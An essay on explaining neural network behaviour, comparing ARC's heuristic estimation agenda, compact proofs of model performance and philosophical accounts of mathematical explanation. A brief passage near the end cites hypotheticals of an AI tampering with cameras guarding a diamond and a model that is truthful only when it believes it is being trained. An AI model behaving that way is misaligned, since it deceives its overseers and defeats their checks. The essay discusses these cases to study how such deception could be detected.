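total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly calling a fair coin toss has a surprise of one bit. A lower total means a better explanation.

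ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each combine the eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs, and the question is why.

- **No explanation.** Each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits.
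- **The final gate is an OR.** This costs 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106.25 bits. The total is 107.25.
- **The NOT gates match.** The NOT gates in the two halves follow a regular pattern, which takes another 15 bits to describe. The halves now tend to disagree, so the chance of TRUE rises to about 78%. The total is 107.17 bits, hardly any improvement.
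- **The AND and OR gates are swapped.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the reverse. This costs 7 more bits. The bottom half now turns out to be exactly the negation of the top half, and "A or not A" is always true. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

Unlike the last explanation, the second and third are not proofs, but they still receive a score, so the method allows for partial explanations. It also allows for facts with no good explanation. If a network has memorized a list of facts and nothing scores better than the list, ARC accepts the list as the explanation.

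But the scores depend on what we think the circuit could have been. Identifying the final gate takes 1 bit only if AND and OR were the two possibilities. There are sixteen ways to turn two true-or-false inputs into one output, and if all of them had been equally likely, identifying the gate would have taken 4 bits. For a trained network, the alternatives are much less obvious.

### Explanations for a computer to use

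None of this requires people to understand the explanation. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 report on its research, the structures inside networks are probably too complex for anyone to take in fully. The explanation ARC imagines is written in a formal language and may be as long and unreadable as the network. An algorithm would use it to estimate, for example, how often the network will do something catastrophic. Random testing is a poor way to estimate this if catastrophes are rare. Suppose one happens exactly when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. We would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see it once, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities, which we can then multiply.

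In 2025 ARC turned this hope into a standard that it calls the matching sampling principle. Every type of network should have an estimator, and every setting of the weights should have an explanation not much longer than the weights themselves. Given the explanation, the estimator should predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would in the same time. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure. If it checks a hundred inputs and the output is 1 each time, it must not extrapolate to other inputs without a structural reason.

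An estimator could still need to check some cases. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of its inputs, when a simple argument predicts 50%. Perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and by luck 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. An explanation would identify the ten bits, but the estimator would still have to go through their combinations to get the 49%.

The principle as first stated had a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the right answer. ARC now divides the input into two parts and requires good estimates of the average over the second part when the first is chosen at random. The first part has far too many possible values for the explanation to list all the answers.

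### Results so far

ARC has met this standard for some untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study simple layered networks with random weights. Their method starts from the input distribution and approximates the means, variances and higher cumulants of each layer in turn. Claim B is a miniature version of this method. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their method is about n times faster than sampling, where n is the number of neurons in a layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they tested the method mainly on ReLU networks.

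With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 to within 30%, whereas most samples of that size would not contain the event at all.

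ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, also from 2026, covers problems that include counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas. ARC's estimates roughly match sampling on that problem but are further behind on one about random matrices.

Trained networks are much harder than random ones. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current method would miss them. The estimator would need some kind of advice about which ones to track, and ARC hopes to update that advice with every step of training. In 2026, ARC announced a public contest to improve its methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes. It wrote in the announcement that even its work on random networks was incomplete, and that trained networks were a challenge even when tiny.

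Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that a process like training could find both. He gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

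### What to leave unexplained

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that he could not see how ARC would decide which facts to take as given when explaining a network. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words go together in its training data, and nothing about the network explains why they do. We have to take some facts like this as given. But then we might also take as given that the model behaves well whenever we test it, and a model that was only pretending to behave well would pass the same tests.

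ARC's answer has since changed. In 2025 it thought it might have to leave even some facts of pure logic unexplained, such as how many pawns a queen is worth in chess. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that it now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chances against a given opponent more accurately than by having them play. ARC would take as given only facts about the outside world, which the network learned from data, and these should be as simple as possible, like "Obama follows Barack". "This model always behaves well" would be too complicated, because it is about as complicated as the model.

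This is a better answer than the old one, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure by saying the fact had no explanation. But it helps only if we can separate what a network has learned about the world from how it computes, and according to the reply, doing that still requires real work.

### Whether logic and statistics belong together

Another critic, who spent about three months at ARC, came to think that its project confused two uses of probability. Mathematicians use it to guess at theorems and scientists use it to model data, but this doesn't mean that one theory covers both proofs and statistics. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* describes how the same critic changed their mind after talking with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle. If every surprising property of a circuit has a reason, some reasons must be theorems and others statistical. Suppose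 a circuit looks for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and outputs 1 only if it finds one. It always outputs 0 because the hypothesis, which Alpöge proved in November 2026, is true. Suppose another circuit scrambles its input into 100 bits that look random. The best reason we can give for not seeing 100 zeros is that the chance is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

The critic still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to fail. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements of this kind have no proof, and cryptographers can hide the reason for a circuit's behavior from anyone without a secret key. Mike Winer, in his 2026 account of ARC's research, says the danger from cryptography is why ARC wants to record a network's structure as it forms during training, instead of searching the finished weights.

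### Whether an estimate explains anything

Running a network a million times gives a good estimate of its average output but doesn't explain it. Christiano and colleagues argue that a heuristic estimate differs from sampling because analyzing a circuit's structure reveals something about why its average is what it is, though they admit they can't make the distinction precise. Winer says ARC still has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

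Even a mechanistic estimate can be right for the wrong reason. In the last row of the table for f, assuming that x and y are independent gives an estimate within 0.004 of the true mean. But y is always either x or 1 − x, so the assumption is false and the argument doesn't explain the mean.

ARC's rule about dividing the input would expose this mistake. When x is 0.1, the mean output would be 0.505 if y were independent of x. In fact y is 0.9 two thirds of the time and 0.1 otherwise, so the mean is about 0.633. One accurate estimate is therefore weak evidence that we have the right explanation, but accurate estimates for many values of x would be much stronger. ARC can't yet provide such evidence for trained networks. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem where the estimator needs to be given information about structure.

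## The case for using short proofs as explanations

Some researchers prefer to keep proof as the standard for explaining networks rather than find a new standard for heuristic arguments. They think a proof about a network can show how well we understand it, provided the proof is short.

Claim A, about the small network f, shows why length might matter. Checking all 10,000 pairs of inputs takes no understanding of the network, but the two-line proof depends on two properties of ReLU. Any proof with fewer steps than there are inputs must rely on some regularity in the network to cover the inputs it doesn't check. The shorter the proof, the more of this regularity we must have found. Preferring short proofs is a little like Kitcher's preference for few patterns, but proof steps are much easier to count than patterns.

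Length can't be the only measure, because "this network is right at least 0% of the time" has a very short proof for every network. We also have to measure how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the network's real accuracy.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues were the first to try this, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. (Our network f does the same for two numbers.) There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to test them all. On average, the networks got 99.92% right.

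The next step was mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights how it gets its results. In a transformer, a component called attention determines how much each part of the input affects the output. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and the network copies whatever gets the most attention. If the input contains 42 and 30, 42 gets almost 3 million times as much attention as 30. If it contains 42 and 41, the ratio is only 3.4, which leaves much less room for error.

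Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program reads the weights and calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and the argument shows that this bound holds for any weights. Nearly all of the proof's length comes from the record of running the program.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies, although 100 of them are variations on one design. The brute-force strategy runs the network on every input. The "cubic" strategy uses the fact that the network has a single layer of attention, and the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values. To prove that the network gets the input 17, 5, 42, 30 right, it is enough to check that it gets right all inputs that contain only 42, 30 and 17, or only 42, 30 and 5. The "sub-cubic" strategies also use the pattern of attention. Numbers far below the largest get so little attention that the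 proof can treat them as a group and assume the worst case for them.

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column estimates how many numbers we would still need to describe the network's behaviour if we knew only the structure that the proof uses. For the brute-force proof, this is about a billion, one number for each of the 64 output scores on each of the 16.8 million inputs.

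The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Making the proof another 16 times shorter weakens the guarantee by 25 more points, even with the averaging trick. The trick bounds the smallest possible value of a sum without trying every combination. Suppose the sum is y + (z − y), where y is between 0 and 100 and z is between 0 and 1. If we minimize each part separately, we get 0 and −100, so we can guarantee only that the total is at least −100. But if we first move the average of the second part over z, ½ − y, to the first part, the parts become ½ and z − ½, and we can guarantee that the total is at least 0. In the networks, knowing which quantities hardly vary shows us where to use the trick, which doubles the guarantee with a proof of about the same length.

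The proofs also gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the interpretation better. Some proof strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of the number receiving it. Among proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for those of the 151 networks where this assumption was closer to the truth. So the guarantee seems to reflect whether the interpretation is right, as well as how much computation the proof uses.

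### Small errors that add up

No interpretation captures a network exactly, and a proof has to assume that whatever the interpretation leaves out causes as much error as possible. Gross and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle. The attention in their networks comes from multiplying several matrices, and the product is almost entirely one simple pattern, with a small remainder. But multiplying the matrices takes time, so a shorter proof would simplify each matrix before combining them. Each simplification leaves a small remainder, and nobody knew a short way to show that these remainders don't add up. If the proof assumes that they do, its bound on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

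If we add 10,000 errors of 0.01 each, the total could be as large as 100, but if their signs are random, it will usually be around 1. To use the smaller figure in a proof, we would have to show that the signs don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, humanly understandable explanation of why such errors stay small.

### Clock arithmetic and permutations

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the method to networks that add numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 is 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers by cosines and sines, but had not worked out how the middle layer combines them. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the layer adds the rectangles up. If a and b are the inputs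 and c is a possible answer, the exact area is

⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where k is one of a few frequencies. This is largest when c is the right answer.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the rectangles missed the true area by 3% to 5%. But the short proof could guarantee only that the error was below a limit that ranged from 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The proof assumes that the curve is as steep as it can be across every rectangle, and it does not account for overestimates partly canceling underestimates. Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate this cancellation quickly.

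One could also prove things about an ideal version of the network. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that certain idealized networks for clock arithmetic almost surely reach perfect accuracy as they get wider. This result helps explain why the method works, but it applies to a particular trained network only once someone shows how close that network is to the ideal.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) supplied this missing step for networks that combine permutations. Such a network takes two of the 120 ways to rearrange five things and has to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as making both in a row. Two earlier teams had given conflicting explanations of these networks, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third that draws on both.

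The proof uses the explanation to build an ideal version of the network that treats all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements alike, so running it once is enough to check them all. The proof then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. If the ideal network scores the right answer above every other answer by more than that, the real network must also give it the highest score.

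They tested this on 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. When the researchers looked at these failures, they found that many of the networks did not work as proposed. Leaving those networks out raises the average guarantee from 50.4% to 91.7%. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks.

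This is better evidence for the method than the results on finding the largest of four numbers, because here failed proofs led people to networks they had misunderstood. A more common test, changing part of a network and checking whether the output changes as expected, might have missed the problem. The researchers who proposed the earlier explanation had run this test, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network for which that explanation could not be true.

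### Larger networks

People had to devise all these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to construct one automatically using a crosscoder, which represents the activity in several layers of a network as a combination of simpler features. The main test was on a small language model that writes stories. The proof goes through the model layer by layer and has to allow for each layer enlarging the errors from previous layers. If every layer could triple an error, ten layers could multiply it by 59,049.

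The proof guarantees nothing about the whole model, but it gives useful bounds within single layers of one type. Part of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron at once. When only the strongest feature was kept at each neuron, a crosscoder trained to avoid this problem preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

Another option is to prove less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from a mechanism that researchers have found on one input and certifies that it persists for similar inputs. Its multi-layer tests cover at most four layers, in an artificial transformer. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), methods that prove facts about networks still work only on small ones.

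### What makes an explanation good

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi have tried to say what an explanation of a network should be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network that has learned to generalize already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the steps by which it gets from input to output. Our explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's. It isn't enough for the outputs to match. They also set four conditions for an explanation in this field:

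- It is about the network itself, not the software around it.
- It refers to real things inside the network.
- It follows causes step by step, without gaps.
- It makes predictions that could turn out false.

These four conditions don't exclude much. A complete record of the arithmetic a network does on one input meets them all, and is also a formal proof of the network's output on that input. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), argues that such a record is not a good explanation, because it is as complicated as the network and treats every input separately.

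The companion paper lists explanatory virtues, which are features that make an explanation more likely to be true. The most important are simplicity, success with new observations, and being hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter while her daughter was in the underworld, but a story about other gods with other quarrels would explain winter just as well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to vary because changing its details changes its predictions.

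Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four methods and find compact proofs promising, because the method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity and penalizes vague explanations. They give compact proofs only moderate credit for appealing to general laws, and give the other three methods none. They also point out that a compact proof evaluates an explanation found in another way. On this view, the proof need not be the explanation itself.

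### Short proofs that explain little

This distinction matters because a short proof can be opaque. *Ken Kunen* (2011), an article on that mathematician's work in algebra, describes a discovery by McCune that a single equation can replace all the usual axioms for groups:

[w((x⁻¹w)⁻¹z)][(yz)⁻¹y] = x

It would be hard to learn what a group is from this equation. The article adds that proofs found by computer in this area are usually not conceptual, and that Kunen thought people who use such programs should look for proofs humans can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but isn't obviously easier to understand.

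A proof can also become shorter for reasons unrelated to the network. Wu and colleagues assume ordinary matrix multiplication when they count steps. For large enough matrices, a faster method such as Strassen's would shorten some proofs without improving our understanding of the network. We can reduce this problem by letting the brute-force proof use the same shortcuts and measuring how much shorter the compact proof still is. Length and understanding don't match exactly in the original experiments either. One sub-cubic strategy in Gross and colleagues' comparison leaves about half as many dimensions unexplained as the one in the table above, yet takes about twice as many operations.

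A defender can reply that nobody has to learn anything from the record of the calculation. In the work on permutations, the explanation is a separate description that assigns each neuron its role. The program uses this description but doesn't assume it is true, so the guarantee holds even if the description is false, though it may be lower. People can read the description and judge it by the proof. This seems right, but the proof then measures how good an explanation is, and something else has to make the description intelligible. If computers start to find both the descriptions and the proofs, a short proof may no longer mean that any person understands the network.

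### Good explanations with loose bounds

The opposite problem is that a correct explanation can get a poor score when it is judged by its proof alone. Yip and colleagues seem to be right about the rectangles, since the actual error is at most 5%, but their proof allows an error of up to 70%.

Wu and colleagues accept that while a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a loose one is only weak evidence against it, because whoever turned the explanation into a proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. They say this may have happened with the earlier explanation that guaranteed nothing.

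Yip and colleagues take a stricter view and blame their loose bound on an incomplete understanding of how the network approximates the area. This is plausible, because they could not say exactly how the errors cancel. But if every loose bound shows a lack of understanding, no example could show that the test is too strict. Their view also assumes that there is always more to understand. If the total of thousands of small errors stays small only because nothing makes them add up in the same direction, we may already know everything about them and still be unable to prove that they are harmless.

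Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might deal with such errors by replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones, citing the paper on the presumption of independence. ARC funded their project and Christiano advised it, so the two approaches were never entirely separate. A mixed explanation would combine a proof of what follows from the structure people have found with a presumption that the remaining errors are unrelated. It could give a realistic estimate of a network's accuracy, but the estimate would be defeasible, because someone might later discover that the errors line up.

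## What each account says about explaining a network

Philosophers developed their accounts of mathematical explanation for theorems, but the accounts can also be applied to claims about a network's behaviour, since these are mathematical statements too. We apply them to the small network f(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). Claim A, that the output is at least as large as both inputs for whole numbers from 0 to 99, can be proved by checking all 10,000 cases or by a two-line argument. Claim B, that the mean output is 2/3 for independent random inputs between 0 and 1, also has an estimate that is not a proof.

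Few papers connect mathematical explanation with explaining neural networks. *Mathematical decisions and non-causal elements of explainable AI* (2019) and *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) suggest that some explanations of AI decisions are mathematical and not causal, like the explanation of why a mother can't share 23 strawberries equally among three children. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers looking for mechanisms inside networks need philosophers' help to clarify their concepts and methods. Christiano and colleagues mention the debate about explanatory proofs in a footnote, but claim only that a proof is more like an explanation than a random sample is. The philosophers did not discuss f, so the verdicts on Claims A and B come from applying their accounts, except where a source states its own verdict.

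### The 10,000 checks and the two lines

Steiner would ask what happens when we replace ReLU with another function. The two-line argument uses only the facts that ReLU(t) is at least 0 and at least t. Here are some replacements, tested on whole numbers t.

| Replacement for ReLU(t) | Always at least 0? | Always at least t? | Is Claim A true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of t | yes | yes | yes |
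| t² | yes | yes | yes |
| Half of ReLU(t) | yes | no | no |
| t | no | yes | no |

The difference x − y takes every whole value from −99 to 99, so Claim A is true exactly when the replacement has both properties on that range. The argument fails exactly when the claim is false, as the proof about √2 did. But Steiner also wanted a property that singles out one object, and these two don't single out ReLU, because the absolute value has them too. Being the smallest function with both properties does single out ReLU, but Claim A doesn't need that. The list of checks fails Steiner's test more badly, because it doesn't make any property of ReLU evident.

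Counterfactual accounts are easier to apply to networks than to numbers, because we can't make 13 composite to see what changes, but we can build a network with half of ReLU and run it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can change a network at any point, as precisely as they like, and repeat the experiment perfectly. Still, these accounts have trouble excluding the list of checks as an explanation. If f(7, 3) had been 5, Claim A would have been false, so every check seems to make a difference.

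Halpern answers this by calling an explanation trivial if we already know it once we know the fact we want to explain. Claim A is the statement that all the checks pass, so the list is a trivial explanation. The two properties of ReLU may not be trivial, at least for someone who thinks Claim A might have been true for another reason.

Lange would presumably find it striking that all 10,000 pairs in Claim A pass. The two lines explain this because they treat every pair alike, while the list makes it look like a coincidence. Intellectual Mathematics quotes Lange's remark that a proof by calculation can make a theorem seem "like an accident of algebra".

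But someone might be struck instead by the symmetry of the claim, since the formula for f treats x and y differently. Another proof deals with that. For every t, ReLU(t) = t + ReLU(−t), so

y + ReLU(x − y) = x + ReLU(y − x).

Swapping the inputs therefore never changes the output. Once we know the output is at least y, it follows that it is at least x. On Lange's account, this proof explains Claim A to anyone who finds its symmetry striking. An externalist should still prefer the two lines, because Claim A doesn't depend on the symmetry. If we replace ReLU with the absolute value, the inputs 7 and 3 give 7 in one order and 11 in the other, but Claim A is still true.

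It is unclear whether checking every input counts as explaining a network under Kitcher's theory. Checking is one strict pattern of argument that settles claims about any network with finitely many inputs, so if we want few patterns, we should favor it, just as we should favor Tarski's decision procedure. A defender can reply that we need other patterns anyway, because checking never covers all real numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that Kitcher wasn't trying to sort individual proofs into those that explain and those that don't.

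Inglis and Mejía-Ramos would clearly favour the two lines, since nobody can hold 10,000 results in working memory. Baker's account is about the claim, not its proofs. Claim A has a short, unified proof, so it isn't accidental, and the long list doesn't change that. Baker treats being accidental as a matter of degree. We do need the two cases in ReLU's definition to prove its two properties, but two cases are far fewer than 10,000.

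Christiano and colleagues consider a similar example, a circuit with n input bits that always outputs 1. They count checking all 2ⁿ inputs as an explanation, but a bad one, because it replaces the question of why the circuit always outputs 1 with the question of why each of 2ⁿ steps happened to work out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the brute-force proof at the lowest of the psychologist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The proof describes how the machine carries out the computation, but they want to know which algorithm it uses.

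### An estimate that is nearly right

The estimate for Claim B treats x − y as Gaussian and gives a mean of 0.663. At most, it explains why the mean is about 0.66, or why it is well above 0.5, but not why it is exactly 2/3.

We can explain the exact mean output with the trick from Lange's coin example. The network outputs the larger of x and y. We choose a third random number z between 0 and 1. For any fixed output m, the chance that z is below m is m, so the overall chance that z is below the output equals the mean output. Since x, y and z are equally likely to be the largest, z is below the larger of x and y two times out of three, and the mean is 2/3. The same argument gives 3/4 for a network that outputs the largest of three numbers, so the explanation also fits Steiner's account.

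The accounts are much less kind to the Gaussian estimate.

| Account | Does the estimate explain Claim B? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steiner | no | It isn't a proof, and many distributions share the mean and variance it uses. |
| Counterfactual | partly | It shows how the mean output changes with the variance of x − y, though not always correctly. |
| Lange | no | It doesn't account for the simplicity of 2/3. |
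| Kitcher | no | It has a false premise, since x − y isn't Gaussian. |
| Inglis and Mejía-Ramos | perhaps | It may help a reader understand why the mean is above 0.5. |
| Baker | no verdict | He asks whether a truth has a unified proof, and Claim B has one. |

Halpern's account most explicitly allows for such an estimate. He accepts partial explanations, which meet his main conditions only with some probability, and considers them better when that probability is higher.

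The estimate goes wrong because it uses the variance of x − y as a substitute for the average distance between x and y. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them, so the mean output is exactly ½ plus half the average distance. The variance usually rises and falls with the average distance. But in the earlier example where y is sometimes x and otherwise 1 − x, the average distance is 1/3, the same as for independent inputs, while the variance is larger. So the estimate rises although the mean stays the same. An externalist can say that the estimate doesn't quite explain the mean, because it uses a quantity that is only closely related to the one the mean depends on.

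ARC's *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* suggests explaining a network by fitting a statistical model to its internal activity, for example one Gaussian for each layer. It adds that Gaussian models are far too simple to explain everything a network does.

### Can a proof fail to explain?

These verdicts depend on four separate questions, and there is most agreement on whether some proofs explain and others don't. Nearly every account makes this distinction, mathematicians largely agreed when they compared nine proofs, and both camps in the debate about networks think poorly of brute force.

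It is less clear whether explaining a network differs from proving facts about it in kind or in degree. Christiano and colleagues treat the difference as one of degree, and it is also one of degree in ARC's surprise accounting. Claim A can't show that there is more to an explanation than being short, because its explanatory proof is also by far the shorter one.

An experiment could separate the two. We could give people pairs of equally long proofs about a network, ask which one explains better, and then have them predict what happens when someone changes a weight. If the proofs they prefer also help them predict better, then calling a proof "explanatory" means more than praising it for being short.

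### Can something other than a proof explain?

This claim is stronger and has fewer supporters. According to *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, work on mathematical explanation since Steiner has almost always been about explanatory proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Wesley Salmon with persuading many philosophers of science that an explanation only has to give information about causes and need not be an argument. But mathematical facts have no causes, so Salmon's view doesn't tell us what should take the place of a proof.

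D'Alessandro's examples also give ARC only limited support. In one, a proved theorem explains why 12 isn't a sum of two squares, and the fact about 12 follows from the theorem with certainty. A heuristic argument is unproved and doesn't guarantee its conclusion.

Christiano and colleagues have a more direct argument. Suppose we run a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and it outputs 1 every time. These runs are more convincing than a heuristic argument that the circuit nearly always outputs 1, because we can't have overlooked a consideration that would overturn the result. But they don't show why the circuit behaves this way. A short proof does, because it reveals the circuit's structure. The proof's certainty seems to have nothing to do with this, so an argument without certainty might reveal structure too.

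I think the argument shows that a heuristic explanation is possible, but not that any particular estimate is one.

 

To show that, we would need a way to tell arguments that reveal structure from those that don't. Christiano and colleagues point out that banning randomness isn't enough, since testing inputs chosen by a fixed but random-looking rule would teach us no more than testing random ones. A more useful test is to scramble a circuit so that its outputs stay the same but its workings become unreadable. Sampling works just as well on the scrambled circuit, while a short proof would require us to unscramble it first. By this standard, the estimate for f belongs with the proofs, because it starts from the formula for f.

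Christiano and colleagues also describe a circuit's structure as logically "upstream" of its outputs. Sampling means reasoning backwards from the outputs to some unknown feature that must be responsible for them, as Aristotle did in his deduction about the planets.

The best evidence would be cases where mathematicians have both a proof and a heuristic argument for a result, and think only the heuristic argument shows why it is true. The lead of primes of the form 4n + 3 comes close, since the squares of primes seem to explain it better than a calculation with zeros does. Nobody seems to have included heuristic arguments in a survey of which proofs explain best, but it would be easy.

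### Can an explanation be open to revision?

Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls on the left half of a frictionless pool table, all moving at one metre per second in random directions. If we treat the balls as independent, each is almost equally likely to be on either half after 20 seconds. This seems to explain why they spread out.

The argument doesn't explain the tiny bias towards the left that remains much later. The estimate implies that this bias shrinks exponentially. But if all 15 balls start by moving almost straight up and down the table, far enough apart sideways, they never collide and stay on the left. The chance of this shrinks only like 1/t¹⁵, where t is the time, so these cases account for most of the bias in the long run. The same argument can therefore give the right reason for one fact and the wrong reason for a closely related one.

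One could insist that an explanation must be true and still accept defeasible ones. If the balls do behave almost independently, an argument that presumes this has a true premise, even if nobody has proved it. If we later found that the premise was false, we would say that we never had an explanation, as with Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem. On this view, calling an explanation defeasible means that our belief that we have one is open to revision.

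The fact we want to explain must also be true. For common network behaviours, we can check this by running the network. For a catastrophe too rare to measure, we would have to use the argument both to find the rate and to explain it. The examples of infinite sums and primes gave much less support for relying on an argument in this way.

Testing heuristic explanations would help more than another definition. Researchers could write them down for many trained networks, use them to predict behaviour on new kinds of input, and count how often the predictions fail.

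### Must people be able to understand it?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks an explanation of a network doesn't have to be one that people can understand. Its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes finding an understandable explanation as much harder than finding any explanation at all. The example is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that has learned that "happy" and "smile" tend to go together. ARC's simplest hope was that explaining this would take no more than 175 billion numbers, which is still far too many for anyone to read.

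Ayonrinde and Jaburi think of explanations as a means to understanding. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalize. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true.

The other accounts divide here as they did over the imaginary billion-line proof. Externalists can agree with ARC, but Inglis and Mejía-Ramos can't. D'Alessandro and Lehet could take either side.

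This dispute is partly about terminology, which no experiment will settle, but it also affects how much support the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can draw from mathematics. When ARC introduces Gowers's no-coincidence principle, it describes a reason as something that would make a listener say "Oh, I get it now". In nearly all the successes behind the principle, people found such a reason. These successes are good evidence that surprising facts often have reasons people can grasp, but weaker evidence that facts without such a reason still have one that a computer could use.

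### What training explains

Unlike a theorem, a trained network has a history. Training adjusts its weights until its outputs are good, whereas no such process made the square root of 2 irrational. So if we ask why a network answers questions well, someone can reply that training selected it for answering well.

This answers a different question. Training explains why a computer now contains these weights, but not why a function with these weights gives good answers, which was already true before anyone trained the network. Cicadas that emerge every 13 years raise a similar pair of questions. Natural selection may explain why insects with this cycle are still around, but we need a fact about prime numbers to see why a 13-year cycle is advantageous.

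Sometimes selection is the only explanation for a network's success. Suppose we generate random networks and give each one ten yes-or-no questions. A network that guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so we can expect to find one that does if we try about a thousand. Its weights needn't contain any reason for its success beyond luck. But with 100 questions, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰, and no feasible search would find such a network by luck alone. The lucky network would also get only about half of new questions right. If a trained network does well on new questions, something must connect them to the old ones, and knowing that training selected for success on the old ones doesn't tell us what does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly say that what we want to explain about networks is how they generalize. They class a network's training and track record as extrinsic reasons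 to believe its predictions, unlike reasons that come from its internal workings.

The same history can also produce networks that work differently. Suppose training selected f for giving the larger of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. It could just as well have selected

h(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(x − 99),

which gives the same outputs for all of those inputs. But for x = 150 and y = 0, f outputs 150 and h outputs 99. "Training selected it" is equally true of both networks, and the list of 10,000 checks is identical too. The two-line argument works for f with any inputs, whereas for h it needs the extra premise that x is at most 99. So it tells us where each network can be trusted, which neither the history nor the list does.

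This matters for safety. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi imagines an AI that guards a diamond and has the goal of making the cameras show that the diamond is still there. We could explain the pictures by saying that the AI is competent and has this goal, but that would be equally true if it were tampering with the cameras. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a similar example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. Its training would explain why it has been truthful so far, but we couldn't tell from that explanation that it is about to stop.

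Whether a history explains anything also depends on what we already know. Halpern repeats the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's example of a man who has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. His job explains his illness to most people, but not to someone who already knew about his job. Engineers who ask why their network works already know that they trained it, so that fact doesn't explain the network's success to them.

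Training might still help in finding the reason. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that finding deductive arguments about a circuit is, in general, as hard as finding proofs. But the step-by-step adjustment that produces a network's weights might also produce the arguments. The training history would then lead to an explanation without being part of it.
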